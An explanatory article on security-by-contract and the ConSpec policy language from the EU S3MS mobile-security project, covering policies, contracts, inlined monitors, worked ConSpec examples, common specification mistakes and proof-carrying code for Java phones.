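# ConSpec and security-by-contract: declared behaviour for mobile applications and agent tools

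## Security-by-contract and the S3MS project

Security-by-contract is a method for running programs on a device without having to trust their developers. The developer ships each program with a contract, a formal statement of everything the program may do with the device's sensitive functions. Before running the program, the device compares the contract with a policy, a formal statement of what the device's owner allows. If the policy allows everything the contract permits, the program runs unmodified. Otherwise, the device can still run the program with a monitor built into its code, which intervenes when the program is about to break the policy.

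The European research project S3MS developed security-by-contract for phones and handheld computers around 2007. It needed one notation for both the contract and the policy, which Aktug and Naliuka (2007) supplied in *ConSpec*. The paper defines a small language in which each text represents a state machine, so software can compare two texts and mathematicians can prove properties of them. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which call tools and load instructions written by people their users have never heard of.

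### Mobile security before 2008

By the mid-2000s, phones could run downloaded Java programs, open Internet connections and send text messages that cost their owners money. On phones with Java Micro Edition, the version of Java for small devices, what a program was allowed to do depended almost entirely on who had signed it. Martinelli, Massacci and colleagues write that a program could perform any security-relevant action if its signer was on the phone's list of trusted parties, while a program from an unknown provider needed the user's approval for each such action.

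Windows CE, Microsoft's operating system for handhelds, offered slightly finer control. According to *Security by Contract on the .NET Platform*, by Desmet, Joosen and colleagues, the system's stricter mode checked a program's digital signature when the program started. If the signature led back to the device's store of trusted certificates, the program ran without restrictions. If it led back to the store of untrusted certificates, the program ran in a partially trusted mode that blocked a fixed set of sensitive services. If the signature was missing, invalid or from an unknown signer, the system asked the user whether to run the program, and if the user agreed, it ran in partially trusted mode. The .NET Compact Framework, the small-device version of Microsoft's .NET platform, added no protection of its own and did not support Code Access Security, the permission system in full .NET.

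Fabio Massacci, the University of Trento professor who coordinated S3MS, was blunter about the "sandbox", a closed environment that gives an untrusted program very little access. "You either allow nothing or everything," he said in *Nomadic devices, the freedom to compute*, an interview from early 2008. This is slightly unfair to Windows CE, which had a middle setting, though that setting was the same for every program. Desmet and colleagues give the example of an electronic tourist guide that a visitor downloads at a train station and uses for a day or two. The guide needs the car's navigation system but has no obvious need for the network or the visitor's files, while most other programs should not have access to the navigation system. Neither of the two modes let the owner set such permissions for each program separately.

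Mobile operators did not want uncertified outside software on their devices, but certification was slow and expensive. According to Massacci, this was why the average phone had almost no third-party software. Many developers were small companies that could not afford certification. Their users were then shown a prompt they had no way to answer, since nobody can tell from a dialogue box what a program will do.

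The expensive signature identified who had made the code but gave no information about how the code behaved. In May 2007 the security company F-Secure received a sample of a commercial spying tool for Symbian phones. Jarno (2007), in *Just because it's Signed doesn't mean it isn't spying on you*, reports that the tool hid from the user and sent information from the phone to a central server, where someone else could read it through a web page. The tool was Symbian-signed, so it installed without warning. Its makers had obtained the certificate under the name RBackupPRO, which suggests backup software. Jarno concedes that the name was technically accurate, because the program did copy the user's data to a server. Desmet and colleagues cite press coverage of signed Symbian spyware from the same month and add that such a program would have passed the Windows CE checks just as easily.

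A contract would have helped with part of this. The makers would have had to declare the uploads, and a policy against uploads would have kept the program from running without restrictions. But the backup program became spyware because somebody installed it without the user's knowledge, and no list of calls to the phone's functions can show that. Someone with enough access to the phone to install the program may also be able to loosen the policy.

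In *Security-by-Contract*, Massacci, Naliuka and Siahaan (2007) proposed that a signature should tie code to a contract as well as certify where the code came from. They described this as a step from trusted code to trustworthy code.

### The project

The European Union funded S3MS (Security of Software and Services for Mobile Systems) under its Sixth Framework Programme (2002 to 2006). CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists the University of Trento as coordinator and twelve other participants, including the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm, the Katholieke Universiteit Leuven, the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, a Microsoft innovation centre in Aachen, the European laboratory of the Japanese operator DoCoMo, and the French company Trusted Logic. The project's public reports start in 2006. The partners showed a prototype to companies in December 2007 and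 planned the final version for February 2008.

S3MS was a fairly small project. CORDIS's *Spotlight on EU projects in trust and security* puts its funding at €2.4 million. The same programme spent €140 million on 37 trust and security projects, an average of about €3.8 million each.

According to CORDIS, S3MS aimed to open the software market for phones and handhelds to third-party applications "beyond the sandbox model", without compromising security or privacy. Network operators and users would decide what an application may do. Contracts would be used throughout a program's life, which required new languages for writing them, modified compilers, loaders that could read them, and runtime systems that could enforce them. The project presented this as an addition to existing security mechanisms rather than a replacement.

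Many people have to change their habits before anyone benefits from security-by-contract. Desmet and colleagues recognised this difficulty and called support for programs without contracts a "make-or-break feature".

### Policies, contracts and monitors

Policies and contracts both concern a program's security-relevant calls, which are its calls to the platform methods that the policy or contract mentions, such as those that open a connection or send a text message. Neither covers what the program computes between these calls.

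Desmet and colleagues describe a policy as an upper limit on what applications *can* do, and a contract as an upper limit on what one application *will* do. Because the contract describes the worst case, a program that declares one message a day and sends none has kept to it. FBK, a research foundation in Trento, gives examples of what the project wanted contracts to cover: silently started phone calls, memory use, secure and insecure web connections, and access from other applications on the device. Massacci adds whether a program may run when the battery is low.

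Policies can also depend on what has already happened. Aktug and Naliuka mention a user who wants to stop an application from sending text messages once it has read certain local files. Code Access Security could not express this rule, because it could only allow or deny a given library call regardless of what the application had done before.

In Massacci's account, users can define their own policies. Desmet and colleagues expect that few people will ever write one, because most phone owners lack the technical skills, and that operators and large employers will write policies centrally and send them out. This second view seems more realistic, and it means that the owner's phone company will often write "the owner's policy".

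Before a program runs, the device matches its contract against the policy by checking that the policy permits every sequence of security-relevant calls that the contract permits. Suppose the tourist guide's contract limits it to the navigation system and a window on the screen, and the policy forbids only the network and files outside the program's own directory. Then the contract matches, and the guide may run.

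Matching compares the contract with the policy without examining the program. It therefore takes little enough computation to be plausible on a phone, but its result is only as good as the contract. Let B be the set of call sequences that the program can produce, C the set that the contract permits, and P the set that the policy permits. The goal is to show that B ⊆ P, meaning that the policy allows everything the program can do. Matching establishes C ⊆ P, so someone must still establish B ⊆ C to reach that result. A developer who declares more behaviour than the program has is honest but may fail the match, while one who leaves behaviour out can pass with a false contract.

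A contract needs compliance evidence, which is shipped with the code to show that the code keeps to the contract. This evidence can be the signature of a third party who has checked the code, a mathematical proof that the device can verify, or a monitor that the developer has built in.

A monitor tracks a running program's security-relevant calls and blocks any that would break the policy. It can run as a separate program, but the two programs must then exchange messages at every security-relevant call, which is slow. The alternative is inlining, which rewrites the program to put the monitor's checks directly around those calls.

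The theory behind such monitors predates S3MS. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) characterised the policies that a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run, and introduced a kind of state machine, the security automaton, for specifying exactly those policies. The automaton's state records whatever matters about the past, and each security-relevant call moves it to a new state. For a limit of five text messages a day, the automaton has six states, for zero to five messages sent so far, and each message moves it up by one. The state for five has no transition for sending, so when the program tries to send a sixth message, the monitor stops the run before the message goes out. This works because the policy is a safety property, which means, in Basin's (2012) summary of Schneider's result, that nothing bad may ever happen on any initial stretch of an acceptable run. A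 run that breaks such a policy has a first bad step, where the monitor can halt the program. A run that breaks a rule like "the program must eventually close every connection it opens" has no such step, because at every point the program might still close the connection later.

### Alice's five text messages

Aktug and Naliuka illustrate the whole method with an example. Alice wants to use third-party applications on her mobile device. Her one policy is that an application must not send more than five text messages per day.

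The company Alpha makes Weather, which sends one text message to the operator's weather service every morning, at a time the user chooses, and displays the forecast that comes back. Another company, Beta, makes HappyBirthday, which goes through the user's address book and sends congratulations to each contact who has a birthday. Neither company knows Alice's limit, but both write contracts about the number of messages because they know users care about it.

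Alpha's contract says that Weather sends at most one message per day. Alice's policy allows five, so the contract matches the policy. Weather runs unmodified, without a monitor slowing it down.

Beta's contract is harder to write because the number of messages depends on an address book whose contents are unknown in advance. The most it can declare is one message for every contact who has a birthday. This declaration is accurate, but it fails the match because it doesn't rule out a sixth birthday on the same day. It fails even if Alice has never had more than two friends to congratulate on any date, since the matching step doesn't have that information. A failed match is therefore not evidence that a program is malicious or would ever have broken the policy.

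HappyBirthday can still run. The device inlines a monitor for Alice's policy, and the program then works as before, a little more slowly, until it tries to send a sixth message in one day. At that point the monitor terminates it. The sixth friend gets no greeting, which seems a tolerable price. (The .NET version that Desmet and colleagues describe is gentler, and cancels only the offending call.)

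The message count in Alice's policy has to survive a restart, or HappyBirthday could send five messages, close, reopen and send five more. The limit applies to each application separately, so Weather and HappyBirthday together may send six messages without either breaking it. ConSpec requires policy writers to state the span that a policy covers, called its scope.

### The order of work

During development, the developer studies typical policies to learn which calls users and operators care about, then writes the contract. Desmet and colleagues propose that a lead developer or analyst draft it before programming starts, perhaps from a template published by an operator, and revise it as the program changes. The developer then produces evidence that the code complies with the contract. Thorough code analysis is demanding and often needs human help, so it is best done at this stage, when the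 developer has powerful machines, the source code and some knowledge of how the program should work. If the analysis fails, the developer can inline a monitor that enforces the contract.

At installation, the device checks that the contract belongs to the code and that the contract complies with the device's policy. A program that fails either check, or has no contract, runs under a monitor that enforces the policy.

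The device adds no run-time checks to a program that passed the match, so the program runs at full speed unless its developer built a monitor into it. A monitor, whether the developer or the device added it, slows the program by running a check at each monitored call.

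## How to write a policy or contract in ConSpec

ConSpec policies and contracts use the same grammar. The writer declares variables that record what the program has done so far, then gives a rule for each method whose calls need restricting. Aktug and Naliuka adapted the design from PSLang, an older language for run-time monitors, and removed many of the features that made PSLang convenient to program in.

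### The parts of a text

A ConSpec text begins with two bounds. MAXINT is the largest integer a variable may hold, the smallest being zero, and MAXLEN is the maximum length of a string. These bounds keep the number of possible states finite, which matching depends on. The published examples leave both lines out.

The next line gives the scope. Object, followed by the name of a class, covers the lifetime of each object of that class. Session covers a single run of one application, Multisession covers all runs of one application, and Global covers all runs of all applications on the device.

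A block headed SECURITY STATE then lists the variables with their types and starting values. Only booleans, integers and strings may appear there.

The rest of the text consists of clauses, each of which opens with a modifier. A BEFORE clause applies when the program is about to call a method, an AFTER clause when the method has returned normally, and an EXCEPTIONAL clause when the method has thrown an exception, which is how Java and .NET methods report an error instead of returning. The method's signature follows the modifier and gives the method's class, name and argument types. The types are needed because Java and .NET allow several methods with the same name.

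The guards follow the word PERFORM, each with a block of updates. A guard is a true-or-false expression over the call's arguments, the security state and, in an AFTER clause, the return value. It can do basic arithmetic, compare numbers, read the fields of objects, and test whether two strings are equal or one begins with the other. It must not change anything. The updates assign new values to variables, and "skip" stands for an empty update.

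At each call, the guards are checked from top to bottom. The first one that holds allows the call and triggers its update, and the remaining guards are ignored. If none holds, an ELSE block can still allow the call. Without an ELSE block, the policy forbids the call.

A method that appears in no clause is unrestricted. Once the writer adds a clause for a method with a given modifier, any case of that event the writer has not explicitly allowed is a violation.

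### A limit of 1,000 bytes

Desmet and colleagues give a small policy that limits how much data a program may send over the network. Here it is in the notation of the original grammar, with a shortened class name and the bounds filled in:

```
MAXINT 100000
MAXLEN 20
SCOPE Session
SECURITY STATE
  int bytesSent = 0;

BEFORE Socket.Send(byte[] array)
PERFORM
  array == null                     -> { skip; }
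  bytesSent + array.Length <= 1000  -> { skip; }

AFTER int sent = Socket.Send(byte[] array)
PERFORM
  true -> { bytesSent = bytesSent + sent; }
```

The policy checks the limit before the call and updates the count afterwards, because Send returns the number of bytes it sent, which may be fewer than the array contains. The first guard handles a call that passes no array, since such a call sends nothing and the second guard would have no array length to read.

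Suppose a program sends 600 bytes and then 350. Both calls satisfy the second guard, and bytesSent is now 950. The program then tries to send a 55-byte array. The array is not null, so the first guard fails. The total would be 1,005, so the second guard fails too, and the policy forbids the call. The policy would have allowed a 50-byte array, which brings the total to exactly 1,000.

MAXINT bounds the integers allowed, so it has to be large enough for sums such as 950 + 55. A bound of 1,000 would be enough for the limit itself but not for this sum, which is 1,005.

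The policy also has a small gap because an AFTER clause covers only normal returns. If Send transmits some bytes and then throws an exception, the policy doesn't count them. A cautious writer would add an EXCEPTIONAL clause that counts the whole array as sent.

The scope decides what the 1,000-byte limit applies to. If a visitor runs the tourist guide twice and a chess game once, Session gives each of the three runs its own 1,000 bytes, so together they may send 3,000. Under Multisession, the guide's two runs share one allowance and the game has another, for a total of 2,000. Under Global, all three runs share 1,000 bytes, so if the guide uses them up, the game cannot send any. Under Object, with Socket as the class, the limit would apply to each network socket separately, so a program could escape it by opening another socket.

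To change the scope from Session to Multisession or Global, a writer also needs to move the counter into persistent state, which survives from one run to the next. The grammar adds a second declaration for this state under those two scopes. If the counter stays in the ordinary security state, the policy still behaves like the Session policy.

This policy never resets the counter to zero. That does no harm under Session, where the counter starts at zero on every run. Under Multisession, the count carries over between runs, so once the guide has sent 1,000 bytes, it can never send anything again on that device.

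Aktug and Naliuka included the two wider scopes because S3MS case studies had shown that many real policies concern an application's whole history, while most policy languages, including PSLang, could not distinguish the current run from earlier ones. But their formal account of monitoring covers only Session scope, as does the fuller treatment in *Provably Correct Runtime Monitoring* (Aktug, Dam and Gurov, 2008). This is a real gap because the limits users care about most, such as those on money spent, need a wider scope.

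### Reading files, then opening connections

The byte policy only counts. A second example uses the order of events, which is where ConSpec goes furthest beyond ordinary permissions. The policy lets an application create new files and read existing ones, but not write to existing ones. Once the application has read an existing file, it needs the user's approval for every connection it opens. Aktug and colleagues write it roughly as follows (the bounds are left out and the argument names shortened):

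```
SCOPE Session
SECURITY STATE
  bool permission = false;
  bool accessed = false;

BEFORE File.Open(string p, string m, string a)
PERFORM
  m.equals("CreateNew")                     -> { skip; }
  m.equals("Open") && a.equals("OpenRead")  -> { accessed = true; }

EXCEPTIONAL File.Open(string p, string m, string a)
PERFORM
  false -> { skip; }

AFTER bool yes = GUI.AskConnect()
PERFORM
  yes   -> { permission = true; }
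  !yes  -> { permission = false; }

BEFORE Connection.Open(string t, string addr)
PERFORM
  !accessed || permission -> { permission = false; }
```

The variable "accessed" records whether the program has read an existing file, and "permission" records whether it has an unused approval. The table traces a program that reads a file, asks the user for approval, opens a connection and then tries to open another.

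| Event | Guard that holds | accessed | permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | – | false | false |
| File.Open on an existing file, for reading | the second | true | false |
| AskConnect returns true | the first | true | true |
| Connection.Open | the only one | true | false |
| Connection.Open again | none | – | – |

The policy allows a run that stops after the first connection but not one that goes on to the second, because opening the first connection used up the approval and the program would have to ask again. If the program had tried to open the existing file for writing, neither `File.Open` guard would have held, and the policy would have stopped the run at its first step.

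The EXCEPTIONAL clause has a guard that can never be true, so any exception from File.Open breaks the policy. The rule is harsh, since a missing file would end the run, but it shows how to forbid an outcome the program doesn't control.

The policy above corrects a mistake in the 2007 version by Aktug and Naliuka. In that version, AskConnect returns a string and the clause has a single guard, for the answer "Yes". If the user answers "No", no guard holds, so under ConSpec's rules the application has broken the policy merely because the user declined a request. The corrected version has a guard for each answer.

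Another gap remains in both versions. If the program gets approval before it reads the file, "permission" stays true after the read, so the program can then open a connection without asking again. Someone who wants approval *after* a file access is unlikely to want this. Setting "permission" to false in the update that sets "accessed" to true would close the gap.

### The automaton behind the text

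Each ConSpec text stands for a ConSpec automaton, which Aktug and Naliuka define as a tuple (Q, A, δ, q₀).

Q is the set of states. Each state assigns a value to every security state variable, so the file policy, with its two booleans, has four states. The byte policy has one state for each value from 0 to MAXINT. The initial state q₀ gives every variable its starting value.

The set A of security-relevant actions consists of before-actions (A♭) and after-actions (A♯). A before-action is a method call. It includes the class, the method, the actual arguments and the contents of the heap, the memory that holds the program's objects. The heap is included because guards may read an object's fields. An after-action is a return from a method. It also includes the return value, or a special mark if the method returned nothing or threw an exception, and the contents of the heap after the call.

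The transition function δ takes a state and an action and gives the next state. For δ(q, a), the first guard that holds in state q in the clause for action a determines which update applies. The function is partial, so some pairs have no value. In the file policy, when "accessed" is true and "permission" is false, δ has no value for Connection.Open, which forbids the call. The function is also deterministic, giving at most one next state, because only the first true guard counts and a text may contain only one clause for each combination of method and modifier. The return type is not part of the method's signature, so a text may not contain two AFTER clauses that differ only in the type of the result.

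Let L be the set of action sequences that the automaton can follow from q₀ without getting stuck. One might expect the policy to allow exactly L. Instead it allows the *enforcement language*

L ∪ L·A♯

which is L together with every sequence in L followed by one more after-action. The extra part is there because calls and returns differ in when a monitor can act. A monitor can stop a forbidden call before it happens, so the call never becomes part of the run. A return has already happened by the time anyone can judge it. If the user's "No" violates the policy, the most that a monitor can do is end the program before its next security-relevant action, and the run will still contain that "No". If the policy allowed only L, no monitor could enforce it.

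Later papers handle the same difficulty differently. Aktug and colleagues add a state, ⊥, that a forbidden return leads to and that the run can't leave, so one forbidden return can occur but nothing security-relevant can follow it. Dam and Lundblad (2010), in *A Proof Carrying Code Framework for Inlined Reference Monitors in Java Bytecode*, treat ⊥ as an error, so any run that reaches it has broken the contract. They therefore require the guards in a return clause to be exhaustive, so that one of them holds whatever the method returns. This rule would have caught the missing "No", and when a text obeys it, all three definitions allow the same runs. The rule seems to cover only normal returns, though, because an example in the same paper has an EXCEPTIONAL clause with no guards, to rule out exceptions while the user is being asked a question.

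### What ConSpec gives up

Erlingsson and Schneider designed PSLang for run-time monitoring only. A PSLang policy also declares variables and lists events, but the code attached to each event resembles ordinary Java. A monitor is easy to build because a tool can insert the policy writer's code into the program almost unchanged, but such code makes the policy hard to reason about. PSLang's designers meant each policy to represent an automaton but never specified how to extract it, which is difficult when the code is so powerful. Aktug and Naliuka add that matching would be undecidable, meaning no algorithm could always determine whether a contract fits a policy.

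Aktug's *Algorithmic Verification Techniques for Mobile Code* gives a reason for each of ConSpec's two main restrictions. Variables have bounded domains so that matching is possible, since standard methods can compare two finite automata. Updates have no loops so that software can generate proofs automatically. To do so, it works backwards through the monitor's code, computing at each instruction what must be true beforehand for the monitor to end up in the right state. For an assignment, it substitutes one expression for another. A loop would require a condition that stays true on every pass, and finding one often takes a person.

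According to Dam and Lundblad, ConSpec corresponds roughly to the part of PSLang that deals with calls and returns, and this part can express every policy that stack inspection, Java's built-in check on which code is responsible for a sensitive call, can. ConSpec's limits are more noticeable in the state a policy can keep. A rule like "no more than one message to each contact" needs a list of the contacts that have already received one, and ConSpec has no lists. Aktug and Naliuka themselves name lists and object references as useful extensions for real policies.

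Policies in Polymer, another policy language for Java, are Java classes that can respond to a violation with a recovery action and then let the program continue. Ligatti's *Policy Enforcement via Program Monitoring* (2006) develops the theory of monitors that take such remedial steps. In ConSpec, by contrast, a writer can say which calls are forbidden but not what should happen instead. This is a disadvantage for users, because a program that gets a harmless substitute for a forbidden call is more useful than one that has stopped. Aktug and Naliuka object to Polymer, as they do to PSLang, because without a formal semantics nobody can prove that the inserted monitor enforces the policy.

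ConSpec's designers also considered temporal logic, which expresses properties such as "A never happens after B". They rejected it because ConSpec has to describe programs as well as requirements, and a handful of logical properties rarely captures everything a program does. The .NET prototype still accepted policies in a temporal logic called 2D-LTL, as well as in ConSpec. For contracts, the most similar approach was model-carrying code, an earlier scheme that shipped programs with automata much like ConSpec's. At the time, it could only test whether values were equal or different, so it could not express a limit such as "at most 1,000 bytes in total".

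### Which features each task supports

Some ConSpec features work for one task but not for another. An appendix by Aktug and Naliuka sets out which features work for static analysis (checking a program's code against a contract without running it), for monitoring and for matching.

Monitoring supports everything in the table. A monitor only has to evaluate the policy at the current call, so it can handle loops, lists, object references and unbounded integers.

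Matching supports all four scopes, booleans, bounded integers, bounded strings and plain assignments. It does not support object references, lists, unbounded types, or updates that contain local variables, conditional branches or loops. The grammar permits local variables in updates, so a legal ConSpec text can still be unsuitable for matching. Guards may also contain conditions on heap objects, but according to the paper, these make matching undecidable.

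Static analysis supports the fewest features. It supports Object and Session scope, booleans and assignments, but Multisession scope, Global scope, bounded integers and strings are marked as unsupported.

A device can match and monitor a contract that contains a bounded integer counter, but the project's static analysis could not show that a program keeps to it. Static analysis therefore works for the file policy, which has two booleans and Session scope, but not for the byte limit. It cannot verify even Weather's contract of one message a day, because the count has to carry over from one run to the next.

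The paper gives no reason for this entry, which probably reflects the limits of the project's tools in 2007 rather than a matter of principle. Three booleans can encode a counter that goes up to five, with a separate guard for each value, so a small bounded integer adds no expressive power. Bounded integers are also harder to match than the plus sign suggests, because a MAXINT of 100,000 gives the byte policy 100,001 states. Automata modulo theory, the technique that S3MS adopted for matching, avoids listing them all.

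### Writing contracts in practice

A contract is usually more specific than a policy, because its writer knows the program. *Provably correct inline monitoring for multithreaded Java-like programs* (Dam, Jacobs and colleagues, 2010) gives the contract of a two-player chess game. The players can exchange moves over the network, at 20 bytes a move, or by text message, at one message a move. The game enforces a maximum of 100 moves. The contract can therefore declare that every network transmission is exactly 20 bytes long and that a run sends no more than 2,000 bytes over the network and no more than 100 text messages. The device policy shown beside it limits traffic to 10,000 bytes and has no rule about the size of each transmission.

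These numbers come from the design of the game, so the contract needs a writer who knows the program well. Even that writer may not know which methods the policies refer to. The operator templates that Desmet and colleagues mention could list those methods and leave the numbers blank.

HappyBirthday shows what to do when no number is available. Suppose the phone has a method that returns the next contact with a birthday. Beta's contract could keep an integer that starts at zero and add one each time this method returns a contact. It would allow a message only when the integer is above zero, and subtract one for each message. This comes close to "one message for every contact who has a birthday", but it does not check that the messages go to those contacts.

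ConSpec has no word for "only", so a developer can't directly state that the tourist guide will only use the navigation system and show a window. Under the definition that Aktug and colleagues use, a program keeps to a contract if its calls to the methods *listed in the contract* follow the rules, so a contract without a clause for network methods allows the program to call them. To rule them out, the developer has to write a BEFORE clause for each one, with a guard that is always false.

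### Common mistakes

The most dangerous mistake in writing a policy is to forget a method. The byte policy restricts only the version of Socket.Send that takes a single argument, an array of bytes. The .NET socket class also has versions of Send that take more arguments, and a separate SendTo method. Each has its own signature, so a program that calls one of them sends data that no clause counts.

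Listing every version would still leave some routes open. A program can call a library method that fetches a web page, and the library then uses the network on the program's behalf. Aktug and colleagues treat each call to the platform as a single step and do not look inside it, so the policy has to name the outer method too. They also leave out reflection, a Java feature that lets a program choose a method by name while it runs, because it makes calls impossible to recognise in advance. With subclasses, the same instruction can invoke different methods depending on the object it acts on. Vanoverberghe and Piessens, in *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language*, call it non-trivial to guarantee that a monitor intercepts every security-relevant event in such a language. A policy writer normally has only the platform's documentation to go on, and so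 is in a worse position than the people who build the monitor.

A prefix test on a URL can accept addresses that the policy writer meant to exclude. Dam and Lundblad tested their system on a traffic-jam reporter that was allowed to connect only to http://local.yahooapis.com. If a policy expresses this rule as a prefix test, an attacker who owns example.com can pass it with a server at http://local.yahooapis.com.example.com, which begins with the same characters. Ending the prefix with a slash prevents this.

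Counters are easy to get wrong by one. The chess contract allows a text message when smsSent <= 100 and adds one after each message. After 100 messages the counter is 100, so the guard still holds and a 101st message goes out. The guard should be smsSent < 100. The network clause in the same contract is correct because it adds the size of the new transmission before comparing the total with the limit. In a contract, this error declares one message too many, which matters only if the policy's limit is exactly 100. In that case, a chess game that never sends more than 100 messages still fails the match. In a policy, the same error would allow every program one extra message.

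A wrong scope is harder to notice because the policy or contract looks right and works in a short test. A Session limit holds within a single run, but restarting the program resets the count.

Alice's limit of five messages *per day* is harder to express in ConSpec, and Aktug and Naliuka never write it out. The only events in the language they define are calls and returns, so a policy has no event for midnight. Guards can read arguments, return values and stored variables, but not a clock.

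A writer could try to get the date from the program's own calls. If the phone has a method that returns today's date, an AFTER clause for that method could store the date and set the message counter to zero whenever the date has changed. But the counter would then reset only when the program called the method. Weather, which may have no reason to call it, would send its forecast requests for five mornings, and the policy would block every request after that. If a malicious program called the method one day and sent nothing, it could send five messages the next day, call the method again, and send five more that same day. Requiring a call to the date method before every message would almost close this loophole, but the policy would then refuse the first message from any program whose developer didn't know the rule.

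In practice, the monitor can enforce a daily limit by checking the date. In Dam and Lundblad's version of ConSpec, guards may use the results of methods that always finish and have no side effects, and a method that reads the date would qualify. The monitor in the .NET prototype could also get system information from a separate service on the device. Either approach would be enough to stop HappyBirthday at its sixth message of the day. Matching Weather's contract against Alice's policy is harder, because the date comes from outside the sequence of calls that the two automata describe, and both would have to treat the start of a new day as the same event.

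## How to show that an application keeps to its contract

Suppose Alpha writes a contract that limits Weather to one message a day, then ships code that sends fifty. Alice's phone checks that the contract matches her policy (C ⊆ P in the earlier notation), so it runs the program without a monitor, even though nobody has established that the program keeps to its contract (B ⊆ C).

A device needs evidence that an application's code complies with its contract. *Automata Modulo Theory (AMT)* (Massacci and Siahaan, 2009) describes a package in which the developer seals the code, the contract and this evidence together. The device checks the evidence before it matches the contract against its own policy.

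### Signatures that carry a meaning

The simplest evidence is a signature. A trusted third party inspects the source code and the contract. If it concludes that the program cannot break the contract, it signs a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the two together. Any later change to either invalidates the signature, so nobody can reuse it to pair a contract with a program that does more than the contract allows.

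Desmet and colleagues built a different version for .NET, in which the third party certifies programs against its own policies and has a separate key pair for each one. A developer submits a program for one of these policies, and the third party signs the program with that policy's private key. An administrator who wants to accept the policy puts its public key on the device. Because the key identifies the policy, a valid signature shows that the third party has certified B ⊆ P directly, and the device does not need to do any matching.

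This makes policies harder to change. If an operator lowers a limit from 1,000 bytes to 900, the old key certifies the wrong policy, and the third party has to certify every program again. If the signature covered the code and the contract, the device itself could match the old contract against the new policy.

Checking a signature is easy, and Windows CE already supported it. But the device has to trust the third party's competence as well as its honesty, and it cannot detect a mistake, because a wrongly certified program runs without a monitor. The developer pays for the initial certification and for another after each update, since new code has a new hash. A signature over a contract makes it precise what is being certified, but does not reduce the cost of certification.

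Massacci and Siahaan also allow the developer's own company to certify the code. That won't convince anyone who distrusts the company, but it means the company has signed a precise claim about what the code does. If Weather sends fifty messages, Alpha has signed a false statement. An ordinary signature, like the one on the Symbian spying tool, contains no claim about the code's behaviour.

### Static verification

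Whoever signs must still check whether the code keeps to the contract. Reading the source may be enough for a small program. For a larger one, the developer or certifier can use a verifier, a tool that reasons about every possible run without running the program.

To use a program verifier, somebody has to translate the contract's automaton into annotations on the program. Each security state variable becomes an extra program variable, and the contract's updates become assignments around the security-relevant calls. Each guard becomes an assertion, a condition that must hold whenever the program reaches that point. The program keeps to the contract if no assertion can fail. Spec#, a Microsoft extension of C#, has annotations of this kind and a verifier that tries to prove them.

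The file policy from the previous section can serve as the tourist guide's contract. The guide reads a saved map, asks the user for permission to connect, and opens a connection only if the answer is yes. The translation puts the assertion `!accessed || permission` before the connection call. The verifier determines that `accessed` is true after the guide reads the map and that `permission` is true after a yes. Since the guide reaches the call only after a yes, the assertion holds.

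If the programmer moves the connection call into a separate method, a verifier that examines one method at a time checks that call without the code that asks the user for permission. The programmer therefore has to add an annotation stating that "permission" is true when the method starts, and the verifier checks this wherever the program calls the method. Loops need similar annotations.

A verified program needs no run-time checks. A failed verification is hard to interpret, though, because the program may break its contract, or the verifier may be too weak to prove that it complies. The project's own analysis, for example, could not handle integer counters. The device must also take the developer's or certifier's word for the result unless it comes with a signature or a proof.

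A device can do the analysis itself if the contracts are simple enough. Gadyatskaya, Massacci and colleagues (2012), in *Load Time Code Validation for Mobile Phone Java Cards*, put a checker on the smart card inside a phone because an independent certifier would be very expensive, especially if it had to negotiate every change of policy. Each program on the card declares which services it offers, which other programs may call them, and which services it calls. A payment program, for example, can open its payment service only to a ticketing program. When a new program arrives, the checker compares its code with its declaration, and the card removes the program if they don't match.

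The checker had to fit into 10 KB of memory and use at most 1 KB of working memory. It meets these limits because its contracts are essentially lists of permitted calls, without ConSpec's counters or rules about order.

### Proofs that the device can check

With proof-carrying code, an idea George Necula published in 1997, the device doesn't have to trust the developer or a certifier. The developer produces a proof that the program keeps to its contract, and the device only has to check it. Checking a proof is usually far easier than producing one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it.

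Proving a property of an entire application is difficult, even for the people who wrote it. Dam and Lundblad avoid most of this work by having the developer first inline a monitor, then prove only that the monitor enforces the contract.

One example contract forbids a program from sending data over the network after it has read the phone's memory. The developer's tool turns the contract into bytecode, the instructions that a Java device runs, and inserts it around the security-relevant calls. The inserted code keeps a boolean, haveRead, and sets it to true when the program reads the phone's memory. Before each network call, the code shuts the program down if haveRead is true.

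The device cannot assume that the inlined monitor is correct, since the developer may have made a mistake or left out the test at one of the calls, so it needs something to compare the monitor with. Dam and Lundblad use a "ghost" monitor, which the device can derive directly from the contract by treating each clause as an instruction for updating some variables. The ghost monitor exists only in annotations, so it never runs and cannot stop the program, and the program cannot access its variables. Its state at each point is the state that a correct monitor would be in. If the program makes a call that the contract forbids, the ghost state becomes ⊥, the error state.

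The proof has to establish one equation, the monitor invariant:

ms = msᵍ

Here ms is the state of the inlined monitor and msᵍ that of the ghost monitor. The equation must hold at the beginning and end of every method, and at every security-relevant call once the ghost monitor has taken that call into account. This is enough to show that the program keeps to its contract. No Java variable can hold the artificial value ⊥, so if ms and msᵍ are always equal, msᵍ is never ⊥ and the program never makes a forbidden call.

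At a network call, the proof considers two cases, starting from a point where the monitors agree:

- If haveRead is true, the inlined code shuts the program down. No run reaches the call, so there is nothing more to prove.
- If haveRead is false, the contract allows the call. Both states stay false, and the monitors still agree.

Suppose a dishonest developer deletes the test. The program now continues to the network call even when haveRead is true. The ghost state becomes ⊥ while haveRead is still true, so the equation no longer holds and the proof fails.

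The rest of the application, which may be hundreds of kilobytes of code, needs only a simple scan. The inlined monitor keeps its state in a field that only an explicit assignment to that field can change. If the scan finds no such assignment in the application's own code, that code cannot make the equation false. Only the inserted blocks need to be reasoned about one instruction at a time, provided that the program cannot jump into the middle of one.

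When the program arrives, the device matches the contract against its policy. It then builds a ghost monitor from the contract, attaches it to the program and checks the developer's annotations against it. Because the device builds the monitor itself, a developer can't cheat by sending one for a weaker contract.

Dam and Lundblad used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to formalise the argument that a valid proof guarantees compliance. They also built the system and tried it on two applications: MobileJam, the traffic-jam reporter mentioned earlier, and a Snake game that can send the player's score to a server and had to follow the rule about phone memory. A PC with a 1.83 GHz processor inserted the monitors and generated the proofs, and a Sony Ericsson W810i phone checked the proofs.

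| | MobileJam | Snake |
|---|---|---|
| Security-relevant calls | 4 | 2 |
| Original size | 428.0 KB | 43.7 KB |
| Size added by the monitor | 4.8 KB | 1.1 KB |
| Size added by the proof | 20.6 KB | 2.6 KB |
| Inlining, on the PC | 10.1 s | 8.6 s |
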